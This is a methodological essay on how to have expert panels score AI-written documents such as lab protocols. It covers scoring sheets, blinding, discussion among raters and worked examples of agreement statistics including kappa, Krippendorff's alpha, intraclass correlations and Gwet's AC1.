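The descriptions probably matter more than the number of points. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of how researchers use human raters to evaluate long texts, distinguishes bare numbers from Likert scales, which have a verbal label for each option. But labels such as "good" and "excellent" aren't much clearer than 4 and 5, so it's better to describe what the document contains.

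### Whether concrete criteria bring more agreement

Experts seem to agree more about what a document contains than about how good it is. In *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (Rovera, Burlacu and colleagues, 2026), three experts answered questions about 24 papers. Some questions were about which research design a paper used, such as an experiment. For the 12 papers that used one of six designs suited to showing cause and effect, the experts also answered 9 to 16 questions about how well the researchers had applied the design. These covered the setting, the data, the statistical methods and the tests that might have exposed a false result.

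The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.926 for identifying the design and 0.753 for assessing it. Both sets of questions were multiple choice, so that format alone didn't remove the disagreement. For the assessment, alpha ranged from 0.649 to 0.833 depending on the design, but with only two papers for each design, these differences may not mean much. The experts were among the paper's authors, and outsiders might have agreed less.

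Agreement between the automated judges in Cochran's study varied even more from one criterion to another. Two models scored 26 answers on four criteria, each with anchors at 1, 5 and 10. The intraclass correlation was 0.81 for how well an answer connected findings from at least two papers, which a judge can partly determine by counting. For groundedness, or whether an answer's claims could be traced to its sources, it was 0.04, which is almost no agreement. Anchors don't guarantee agreement if the criterion is too broad.

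When two people checked 100 claims against the passages cited for them, they agreed on 94. This isn't directly comparable to the 0.04, because people and models may judge differently. Still, it supports having raters check specific statements instead of giving an impression of a document's accuracy.

None of this proves that concrete wording causes agreement. Cochran notes that the four criteria differed in other ways, and that a proper test would compare versions of the same criterion written at several levels of precision. Raters can also disagree on yes-or-no questions. In *VideoWeaver*, three people gave the same answer in 67% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips.

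A trial on a few spare documents can show which criteria are unclear. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) chose which checklist items to rewrite by looking at where a person and several models disagreed. It measured the original disagreements on studies of post-traumatic stress disorder, then tested the new wording in other fields too. Testing revised criteria on new documents is important. The SCOPE researchers revised their scoring guide until an expert and the automated judge agreed well enough, but they appear to have measured the final agreement on the same 60 plans, so agreement on new plans could be lower.

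### What a checklist can leave out

The main objection to concrete criteria is that they can raise agreement by leaving out what matters most. Five raters will easily agree that a protocol has a control and states a sample size, but they may find it much harder to agree on whether the experiment is worth doing. If the evaluator drops that question, agreement will rise and the scores will measure the protocol's quality less well.

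The 78-item checklist in *FundingClaw* shows how this can happen. It has nine points for figures and only five for feasibility and risk. In one test, the researchers removed the section that listed a proposal's innovations. Several items required the judge to match earlier work to a named innovation, so the score for the applicants' research record and resources fell to 27.8%, even though their record was no worse than before.

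One option is to keep the checklist but also ask for a separate overall score. Liu and colleagues told their human reviewers that the overall score didn't have to equal the average, and that a critical weakness in one area should lower it. *BenchBench-Protocol* also had reviewers rate the overall quality of each question, and excluded any question with a low overall rating even if its other ratings were high.

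Adding an overall score to the checklist is a good way to capture faults that the criteria miss, provided that raters notice them. But it brings back some of the disagreement that the checklist was supposed to remove, because experts weigh faults differently. Raters should therefore give a reason for the overall score, and the evaluator should publish that score separately from the scores on each criterion. If several raters mention a fault that the form doesn't cover, the next version of the form should include it.

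### A scoring sheet for the coated-steel protocols

This sheet adds a clarity criterion, which the two technicians are on the panel to judge. Detail concerns missing information, and clarity concerns information that a reader could misunderstand.

Protocol number: ____  Rater: ____  Start time: ____  End time: ____

Request: Write a protocol to test whether the coating kills *Staphylococcus aureus* on dry steel within two hours.

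Intended reader: A technician who has tested antibacterial surfaces before, but not by this method.

Experts should read the whole protocol before scoring it. They should use whole numbers, with 2 and 4 for cases between the descriptions. They should count each fault under one criterion only, give its step number, and ignore length and tone. An expert who doesn't know enough to judge something should write "can't judge" instead of guessing.

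| Part 1: Does the protocol do the following? | Yes, no or can't judge |
|---|---|
| State a hypothesis that a result could contradict | |
| Include uncoated steel for comparison | |
| Check that leftover disinfectant doesn't stop bacteria from growing | |
| Use steel from at least three coating batches | |
| Start with enough bacteria to show the expected drop | |
| Explain in advance how to calculate the result | |
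| Say what result would count against the coating | |

| Part 2: Criterion | 1 | 3 | 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Doesn't test whether the coating kills bacteria on dry steel | Tests this, but with the wrong bacterium or time | Tests exactly what the request asks | |
| Accuracy (check the ten marked statements) | An error would make the result wrong or put someone at risk | Errors need correcting but would hardly affect the result | No errors found | |
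| Level of detail | The technician would have to design part of the test | The technician would have to ask two or three questions | The technician could start without asking anything | |
| Clarity | The technician couldn't follow the order of the steps | Two or three instructions could mean different things | Every instruction has one reasonable meaning | |
| Experimental design | The result couldn't show whether the coating works | The result could show this, but a weakness leaves some doubt | The result would give a clear answer either way | |

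| Part 3: Overall judgment | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does any single fault make the protocol unusable? If so, which step is it in? | |
| Overall score, which need not be the average (1 = start again, 3 = usable after a specialist revises it, 5 = ready to use) | |
| Main reason for the overall score, including anything Parts 1 and 2 don't cover | |

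## Running the rating and deciding whether experts should confer

Once the scoring sheet is ready, the five raters should each score the protocols alone before discussing any of them. The evaluator can hold a discussion later, but can't get a rater's independent opinion after the rater has heard everyone else's.

### Hiding who wrote the documents

Raters who suspect that a model wrote a document may score it differently. Someone outside the panel should therefore remove model names and stock phrases and give every document the same formatting and layout, without changing its content.

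Blinding raters to authorship can fail because they recognize a model's style. To check, the evaluator can ask raters to guess, after they score each document, whether a person or a model wrote it. If half the documents are by people and raters guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

It's harder to tell whether the guesses affected the scores. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a comparison of research ideas from models and people, includes three examples. A real paper got 25 out of 100 overall, and its reviewer thought AI had written it. A proposal by a small Qwen model got 50, and its reviewer also guessed AI. A proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 got 75, and its reviewer thought a person had written it. The reviewers may have scored the first two lower because they suspected AI, or they may have assumed that weak work came from a model. Asking raters for the reason behind each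 guess helps show whether they recognized the style, such as a particular phrase, or judged the content, such as a missing control.

Experts don't always spot a model's work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) entered two model-written proposals in a real selection meeting for research projects, after picking them from 40 and lightly editing the style. Nobody noticed that a model had written them, although one came last and the other 37th out of 74.

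A scoring scale can also undermine blinding. In the main TASTE study, a 1 meant a typical language model's idea and a 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced researcher. The instructions warned raters not to just pick out text that sounded like a model's, but with a scale like this, raters may still score a proposal by who they think wrote it.

### Order, practice and assignment

Each rater should get the protocols in a different random order. Raters may become stricter as they go, and an average protocol looks better after a terrible one. If all five raters use the same order, these effects shift the same protocols' scores for everyone, so the raters will still agree with each other. With separate orders, the evaluator can average the scores raters gave to their first protocol, their second, and so on. A steady rise or fall in these averages means that the raters' standards drifted.

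When raters choose between two documents, the one they see first may have an advantage. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of models' research ideas, used an automated judge to compare 1,200 pairs twice, reversing the order the second time. If the winner changes with the order, the judge was responding to position. A person would remember the first comparison, so a panel should instead randomize which document each rater sees first, then check that the document shown first wins about half the time.

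Before starting, raters should practice on two or three spare documents and compare how they understood the form. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of how clinical trial researchers collect expert judgments, warns that misunderstanding the task can cause major discrepancies between experts. A confused rater often ranks the documents differently from the other four, but so does a rater who alone notices a fault. The evaluator has to read the rater's reasons to tell whether the rater was confused or found a fault the others missed.

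If the evaluator corrects raters during practice until they give the "right" scores, they'll agree because they have all learned the evaluator's opinion, and no one will be able to tell that from the data. Practice should teach raters what the form means, not how good the sample documents are.

A crossed design, in which every rater reads every protocol, is best if raters have time for it. With 60 protocols at 45 minutes each, every rater would need 45 hours. The evaluator could instead give each protocol to two raters and rotate the pairs. Five raters form ten pairs, so each pair would share six protocols and each rater would read 24. Raters A and B shouldn't read one batch while C, D and E read another, because the evaluator couldn't compare the two groups' standards without protocols rated by both.

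### Workload and private scores

In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) recommend asking experts no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Their experts give numerical estimates, such as the size of an animal population, so the limit doesn't transfer directly to long documents. For the coated-steel panel, five protocols a day over four days seems reasonable, with just under four hours of reading and scoring each day.

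Tired raters tend to spend less time on each protocol and write shorter reasons. They may also give more 3s, or give a protocol the same score on every criterion. The start and end times on the scoring sheet help reveal fatigue, and so do the random orders, because each rater will be scoring different protocols when tired.

Raters should give a reason for each score and say how confident they are. The evaluator should then save these answers where nobody can change them. Hemming and colleagues ask experts not to discuss the questions with each other before the group discussion, but let them consult anyone else. That's risky in a small field, where two raters may consult the same person. The clearest sign that raters have conferred is that they give the same score for the same unusual or mistaken reason.

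### Why agreement has to come from the private scores

In *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate 12 texts for patients using DISCERN, an established 16-item questionnaire. The clinicians didn't know which of four models had written each text. The intraclass correlation for their independent total scores was 0.87, which is high, and they disagreed on only 14 of the 192 item scores. They then discussed those 14 and adopted the majority view when they couldn't agree, which brought agreement to 100%.

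The procedure guaranteed that 100%, so readers can't learn anything about the clinicians from it. Three people who had scored the texts at random would also reach 100% if they had to settle on one score for each item. The 0.87 is informative, and Miao and colleagues were right to calculate it before the discussion. If they had reported only the 100%, readers couldn't have told whether the clinicians had agreed about the texts or just given way to each other.

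*The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a study of judgment in long tasks, reports a similar figure. Reviewers agreed with the study's labels in 170 of 172 judgments (98.8%), but they made those judgments after learning the outcome.

Agreement among experts who have just conferred can't show whether conferring helped. A better test is whether their revised scores are closer than their original ones to the scores of experts who didn't take part.

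### Ten researchers who conferred in pairs

Baig and colleagues did this with 135 short research proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. They wanted to build a test of how well models predict experts' choices. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 prompts.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. Each researcher spent 90 minutes alone on a group of five prompts, scoring the 15 proposals from 1 to 5 and marking their confidence for each prompt as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements for 60 minutes, after which each researcher revised their scores and confidence.

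To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues noted which of two proposals for the same prompt a researcher had scored higher. They then checked whether the two researchers in the other pair had the same preference. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results by the first researcher's confidence, with the number of comparisons in parentheses. (The numbers appear to include some ties, which the percentages leave out.)

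| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Overall agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after, a change small enough to be chance. Among strong-confidence judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. The improvement from 53% to 68% in the paper's abstract compares all the judgments before discussion with only the strong-confidence ones after it.

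Even that smaller rise is uncertain. Excluding ties, it is based on 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after. The nine-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 17 points, and probably more, because many comparisons share a rater or a proposal.

The two strong-confidence groups also don't consist of the same judgments. A researcher who heard a good objection could have lowered their confidence from strong to medium. Agreement among strong-confidence judgments could then rise without anyone changing a preference, because the doubtful judgments had moved to another row of the table. Agreement at weak and medium confidence did fall, which is consistent with this explanation but could also be due to chance.

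Discussion would still be useful if it helped experts learn which of their opinions to trust. But an evaluator who needs a score for every document can't throw away the four-fifths of judgments made without strong confidence.

Baig and colleagues also tested whether averaging partners' scores could replace discussion. They took the judgments that researchers had made with strong confidence before discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. Agreement was 57% on 44 comparisons, no better than the 59% without averaging, and they conclude that discussion adds information. This is weak evidence, since the 57% comes from judgments that were strong before discussion and the 68% from judgments that were strong afterward. A fairer test would use the same pairs of proposals for both.

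One researcher made 30 of the 58 strong-confidence judgments after discussion. That researcher's agreement with the other pair was 62% on those judgments, barely above the 59% on all the judgments the researcher made before discussion. Three researchers made no strong-confidence judgments after discussion. Agreement for the remaining six rose from about 52% to 75%, but the 75% is based on only 28 judgments.

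After discussion, agreement was higher when the scores differed more. Among strong-confidence judgments, requiring a gap of at least two points raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same prompt, but left only 19 comparisons. For proposals on different prompts, it raised agreement from 64% on 914 comparisons to 79% on 147. Often nobody in the other pair had scored both of those proposals, so the researchers combined scores from two people. Before discussion, a two-point gap didn't help with proposals on the same prompt, where agreement on strong-confidence judgments was 46%.

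The finished test contains 92 pairs of proposals that passed these filters, with a limit on how often any proposal could appear. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of its answers, or 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. These estimates may be a little high, because they come from the same data used to identify which filters raised agreement. They also apply only to pairs about which one researcher had a strong, clear preference. Across all the proposals in the study, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

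### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a model, Claude Fable 5, to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The model also devised the categories, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work elsewhere | 23% | Raters with narrower expertise, or better evidence |
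| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Weights fixed in advance |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | More time, and a check against the text |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | A shared list of earlier work |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% | A separate score for clarity |
| Different views of how well a proposal answered its prompt | 5% | Clearer instructions |
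| Other | 19% | Unclear |

A better procedure could probably remove most of the misreadings and gaps in knowledge, which together caused about a quarter of the disagreements. Clearer instructions might help less than expected, because the researchers had already told the experts not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, and some still disagreed about it. Confusing text is a fault in the document, so an evaluator should let it lower the score instead of explaining what the model meant.

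The two largest causes are harder to remove. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step that other work could build on. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another. They understood each other but kept their rankings. The evaluator could have given both of them the same fixed weights for combining their opinions into an overall score, but that would have meant choosing whose values counted. When experts disagree like this, the evaluator should report the disagreement as a finding.

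### Whether ten minutes is enough

A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little to form a considered opinion. The ten-minute figure is right, since 90 minutes for 15 proposals is six minutes each and the discussion adds four. The proposals were about 280 words long, so six minutes was enough to read one carefully but not to look up earlier work or think through whether the experiment would succeed.

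The number of misreadings supports the objection. In another round of ratings, researchers compared model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each kind won about half the time. The raters also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the result couldn't show that the two kinds were equally good. Baig and colleagues themselves blame these results on a lack of time and the absence of discussion. More time would probably not have settled the disagreements about values, though.

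### Structured discussion

The Delphi method is the oldest well-known way to structure an exchange between experts. As *Forecasting* (2020) describes it, experts answer a survey anonymously, and an organizer sends them a statistical summary of everyone's answers. They can then revise their own answers, and the process repeats until they reach a consensus or nobody wants to make further changes. Anonymity keeps a famous expert from dominating, but a statistical summary may not reveal that someone misread the question.

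Hemming and colleagues describe the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which adds a discussion among the experts. Experts first make private estimates, then see everyone's estimates under codenames and discuss the differences with a facilitator. They then make a second private estimate, and the organizer averages the results. The experts don't have to agree, and they use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test each other's reasoning.

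In one example, experts estimated the density of starfish on a reef. All but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or lower, and the remaining guess was so high that it raised the average to 10.16. After a discussion, three experts changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14. Using the median instead of the average would have removed most of the error without a discussion.

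Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, tested IDEA on questions with known answers. Five groups of five people judged how likely 25 findings from social and behavioral science were to hold up in repeat studies that other researchers had already run. They spent about 15 minutes on each finding alone and another 15 in discussion. Afterward, 254 of the 625 estimates were more accurate, 121 were less accurate and 250 hadn't changed. The average gain was modest, but 20 of the 25 people became more accurate overall.

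This is better evidence for discussion than TASTE provides, because it measures accuracy and not just agreement. But judging whether a finding held up is a narrower task than judging whether a research plan is good, and participants could discuss concrete clues such as the size of the original effect.

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked an audience of 5,180 people factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on an answer in groups of five, then answered alone again. Discussion reduced the error of their private answers by an average of 31%. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 people's first answers.

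The result for a single group is more relevant to a panel of five. One group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first answers. Discussion made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups. The benefit therefore came from combining several groups, which an evaluator with only one panel can't do.

Reviewers of papers and grants show the same pattern. According to *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, earlier studies found that discussion makes reviewers in the same group agree more, but doesn't improve agreement between groups that discuss the same submission separately, and often reduces it. Two panels could therefore each become nearly unanimous and still reach opposite conclusions.

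Discussion may also favor the lowest score. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers assessed each study, first alone and then together. Their final rating matched the lowest independent rating in 21 of 27 cases and was one level higher in the other six. The researchers take this as a sign that discussion uncovers problems some reviewers missed. That's plausible, but low scores may also be more persuasive than they should be. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers saw scores from invented colleagues. The reviewers lowered their high scores 64% of the time but raised their low scores only 24% of the time.

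### When the coated-steel panel should confer

If the evaluator only wants to know which of two systems writes better protocols, the five raters don't need to confer. Averaging their private scores is enough, and a discussion could lead all five to make the same error instead of partly independent ones.

A discussion is more useful when a laboratory is going to use the protocols, because one fault that four raters missed could ruin the test. The panel can limit the discussion to those of the 20 protocols where two raters differ by at least two points on any criterion, or where someone has reported a fault that makes the protocol unusable. If there are eight of these, discussing each for 15 minutes would take two hours and cost $800 at the panel's hourly rate.

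The facilitator should be someone who hasn't scored the protocols, and should ask raters to point to the step that led to each score. If one rater says a protocol doesn't neutralize leftover disinfectant, the others can check. Everyone then scores the protocol again in private and gives a reason for any change. Raters can lower a score because they overlooked a step, but not just because the others seemed sure.

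Holding the discussion in writing would let raters use codenames. Rastogi and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers at an AI conference to discussions with or without names, and found small differences favoring anonymity. Senior reviewers, for instance, wrote an average of 0.49 comments per paper without names and 0.40 with them. But a call is quicker, and five people from a small field might recognize each other anyway.

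The evaluator should publish the average scores from before and after the discussion, but calculate reliability only from the scores given before it. To test whether the discussion helped, the evaluator can split the panel into a pair and a group of three that talk separately, then check whether the two groups' scores moved closer together. With so few people and protocols, only a large effect would be visible.

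## Measuring agreement between raters

Suppose the five raters have privately scored six protocols for experimental design, using the scale from 1 to 5. The scores below are invented.

| Document | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D | Rater E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| D3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
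| D5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| D6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

All five raters gave D3 a 2, but the scores for D2 range from 1 to 4. Rater C is lenient, averaging 4, and rater D is severe, averaging 2. An evaluator could correctly report the agreement in this table as 0.16, 0.80 or several numbers in between, depending on the statistic used.

### Exact matches and Fleiss' kappa

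The simplest measure is how often two raters give a document the same score. The panel's ten pairs of raters make 60 comparisons across the six documents. D3 has ten matches, D2 has three, and the other four documents have two each, for a total of 21 matches out of 60, or 35%.

Some of these matches would happen by luck. The table contains three 1s, ten 2s, six 3s, six 4s and five 5s. If two raters picked their scores at random from this mix, the probability that they would match is:

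*P*chance = (3/30)² + (10/30)² + (6/30)² + (6/30)² + (5/30)² = 0.229

Fleiss' kappa is the improvement over chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

κ = (*P*observed − *P*chance) / (1 − *P*chance) = (0.350 − 0.229) / (1 − 0.229) = 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Cohen's kappa, an older version for two raters, estimates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each score.

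Both kinds of kappa measure how often raters choose the same category, after allowing for chance. They suit unordered categories, such as types of research design, better than quality scores, because a 4 and a 5 count as a complete mismatch, just as a 1 and a 5 do.

### Credit for near misses

Cohen's kappa for raters B and E is only 0.14, even though they gave two documents the same score and were one point apart on the other four. Most people would consider those scores fairly close.

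Weighted kappa gives partial credit for scores that are close. Each pair of scores gets a penalty that grows with the distance between them, and the formula compares the average penalty with the one expected by chance:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of points between the two scores. B and E have an average penalty of 0.67, and pairing their scores at random would give 1.33, so weighted kappa is 0.50. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of that number. The average penalty is still 0.67, but random pairing would give 2.67, so weighted kappa is 0.75. A published weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states the weights.

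Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way for any number of raters, even if some scores are missing. It comes in several versions. The one for interval data assumes that each step on the scale is the same size, and uses the squared distance as the penalty:

α = 1 − (average squared difference within documents / average squared difference among all scores)

In the table, the average squared difference between two scores is 2.33 for the 60 pairs from the same document and 3.31 for all 435 possible pairs. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2.33/3.31 = 0.30. It measures how much closer two scores are when they belong to the same document than when they come from anywhere in the table.

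### Separating documents, severity and other disagreement

Alpha combines differences in severity with disagreements about particular documents. Rater D scores nearly everything low, which is a difference in severity. Rater A gave document D2 a 1, while B, C and E each gave it a 4. Severity can't explain that gap, because A's average is the same as B's and E's.

An analysis of variance separates the two. The squared distances of the 30 scores from their overall average of 3 add up to 48. The documents' averages account for 20 of this, which is the sum of their squared distances from 3, multiplied by five, the number of raters. The same calculation for the raters' averages, multiplied by six, the number of documents, gives 12. The remaining 16 is the residual, which contains both disagreements about particular documents and inconsistency.

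Each sum is then divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of values that can vary independently. The result is a mean square.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 20 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Raters | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Residual | 16 | 20 | 0.8 |

Even if the six documents were equally good, their averages would differ a little by chance, so the residual has to be subtracted. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain how to estimate the three variances:

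- Documents: (4.0 − 0.8) / 5 raters = 0.64
- Severity: (3.0 − 0.8) / 6 documents = 0.37
- Residual: 0.80

The total is 1.81, so real differences between the documents account for only about a third of the variation in individual scores.

The mean squares also provide a test of whether the raters really differ in severity. The ratio of the raters' mean square to the residual mean square is 3.0/0.8 = 3.75. If all five raters were equally severe, a ratio at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time. Liljequist and colleagues point out that this test can miss small differences in severity when there are few documents and can detect differences too small to matter when there are many.

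### Four intraclass correlations

An intraclass correlation (ICC) is the variance between documents divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Its forms differ in what counts as error. The usual numbering comes from *Intraclass correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979), which set out six forms. In the four below, differences in raters' severity count as error if the first number is 2 but not if it is 3. The second number is how many raters' scores are averaged. In the formulas, *d* is the variance between documents, *s* is the variance in raters' severity and *e* is the residual variance.

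| Form | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(2,1) | *d* / (*d* + *s* + *e*) | 0.64 / 1.81 = 0.35 | Can readers rely on the exact score from one rater? |
| ICC(2,5) | *d* / (*d* + (*s* + *e*)/5) | 0.64 / 0.87 = 0.73 | Can readers rely on the exact average of five raters? |
| ICC(3,1) | *d* / (*d* + *e*) | 0.64 / 1.44 = 0.44 | Can one rater tell better documents from worse ones? |
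| ICC(3,5) | *d* / (*d* + *e*/5) | 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80 | Can the average of five raters do so? |

Statisticians call the forms that include severity "agreement" and those that exclude it "consistency". Consistency is enough for comparing documents that the same raters have scored, but not for judging whether they meet a threshold. If a second rater as severe as D had replaced C, the averages would have been about 0.4 points lower. D1 and D5, which average exactly 4, would probably have missed a threshold of 4.

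The numbering can be confusing because Shrout and Fleiss intended the third form for cases where the raters are the only ones of interest. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark argue in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that such cases seldom if ever occur. Whether the raters represent a larger population is also a separate question from whether their severity matters. A study is therefore clearer if it gives the form in words, such as "agreement, average of five raters".

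All four formulas assume a crossed design, in which every rater scores every document. If different pairs of raters score different documents, differences in the raters' severity can change even the ranking of the documents. Ten Hove and colleagues provide versions of the ICC for these incomplete designs.

### What "moderate" and "good" mean

Many studies use words to describe their agreement statistics. For kappa, the usual words come from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. For ICCs, many researchers use those in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016).

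| Landis and Koch, for kappa | Koo and Li, for ICCs |
|---|---|
| Below 0: poor | Below 0.50: poor |
| 0 to 0.20: slight | 0.50 to 0.75: moderate |
| 0.21 to 0.40: fair | 0.75 to 0.90: good |
| 0.41 to 0.60: moderate | Above 0.90: excellent |
| 0.61 to 0.80: substantial | |
| 0.81 to 1.00: almost perfect | |

The scores in the six-document table would count as slight agreement by Fleiss' kappa (0.16), poor by ICC(2,1) (0.35), moderate by ICC(2,5) (0.73) and good by ICC(3,5) (0.80). Ten Hove and colleagues likewise report that the label for a single dataset can range from poor to almost perfect depending on the statistic, and warn that researchers could look for the statistic that makes their results look best.

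The boundaries between labels such as "poor" and "moderate" are conventions. Landis and Koch called their own divisions arbitrary, and Koo and Li write that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. The two scales also conflict, because 0.45 is moderate for a kappa and poor for an ICC. Whether a value is high enough depends on how the scores will be used. An ICC of 0.6 might be plenty for comparing two systems over 100 documents, because errors on individual documents largely cancel out, but it would be worrying if a laboratory were using the scores to choose a single protocol to run.

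### When nearly all the scores are the same

Kappa can be very low even when raters almost always agree. Suppose that two raters check two sets of 100 protocols for a comparison with uncoated steel. In each set they disagree about ten protocols, and each rater says "no" to five of those ten.

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 90 |
| Both say no | 45 | 0 |
| One says yes, the other no | 10 | 10 |
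| Exact agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance, under kappa | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the skewed set, each rater says "yes" 95% of the time. Two people who did that at random would agree on 90.5% of protocols, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues demonstrate it in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) with three evaluators who judged the quality of 57 clinical trials, and they favor an alternative to kappa called AC1.

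The statistician Kilem Gwet devised AC1. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

*P*chance = [sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the categories] / (number of categories − 1)

Here *p* is the share of all answers that fall in a category. In the skewed set, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. For the six-document table, where no score dominates, AC1 is 0.19, close to the kappa of 0.16. A weighted version, AC2, counts close scores as partial agreement.

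The choice of statistic can change how a study describes its agreement. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* applied both statistics to the same diagnoses of a personality disorder. For one pair of raters, kappa was 0.565 ("moderate") and AC1 was 0.757 ("substantial"). But AC1 is usually higher on skewed data, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1.

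AC1 can also mislead, because it can be high even when raters answer at random. If the raters ignored the protocols and each marked five of the 100 "no" at random, they would still agree about 90.5% of the time, and their AC1 would be about 0.9. In the skewed set above, the raters never marked the same protocol "no". That matters little to someone who only wants to know roughly how many protocols include the control, but for someone who needs to find the protocols that lack it, the kappa of −0.05 is the more useful warning.

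*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) uses AC1 and AC2 because one answer made up at least 85% of the ratings on several items. Two clinical experts rated model-written descriptions of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. With the paper's main method, the experts' AC1 was 1.00 on whether a description included exposure to trauma. However, 85% to 100% of the descriptions met each diagnostic criterion, so the experts had few chances to show that they could spot one that didn't.

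Alpha and ICCs also fall when documents are similar in quality. If the evaluator removes D1 and D5, the two best documents in the six-document table, exact matches between raters rise from 35% to 43% of comparisons. But the remaining four documents all average 2 or 3, so alpha falls from 0.30 to 0.07 and ICC(2,1) falls from 0.35 to 0.12. If every rater gives every document a 4, agreement is perfect, but kappa, alpha and the ICC are undefined because their formulas divide zero by zero.

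### Two studies with high agreement and low alpha

In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven experts to assess 24 papers on whether a virus might cause breast cancer. Each paper had three readers. The experts reached what the study calls consensus on 310 of 336 multiple-choice answers (92%), but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34.

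"Consensus" here means that at least two of the three experts gave the same answer, which can easily happen by chance. Some questions had four options: the paper supported a criterion, refuted it, left it uncertain or didn't examine it. Three people choosing among four options at random would reach consensus 62.5% of the time. If they each had a 70% chance of choosing one option and a 10% chance of choosing each of the others, they would reach it 87% of the time. On a question with two options, consensus would be guaranteed.

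Kokkas and colleagues chose not to use alpha because, with so few raters, one differing answer has a large effect on it. The same is true of the measure they used instead, the share of pairs of experts who gave the same answer, which drops from 100% to 33% when one of three experts disagrees. This measure also doesn't correct for chance agreement.

Skewed answers would be a better reason to distrust the alpha. If experts nearly always said that a paper hadn't examined a criterion, alpha could be low even though their answers were sensible. But the low value could equally mean that the experts often disagreed on the few answers that varied. Knowing the share of answers each option received on each question would help show which explanation is right. The difference matters because the study tested models by checking whether adding their answers reduced the experts' agreement, and a model can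 pass that test more easily when the experts agree less with each other.

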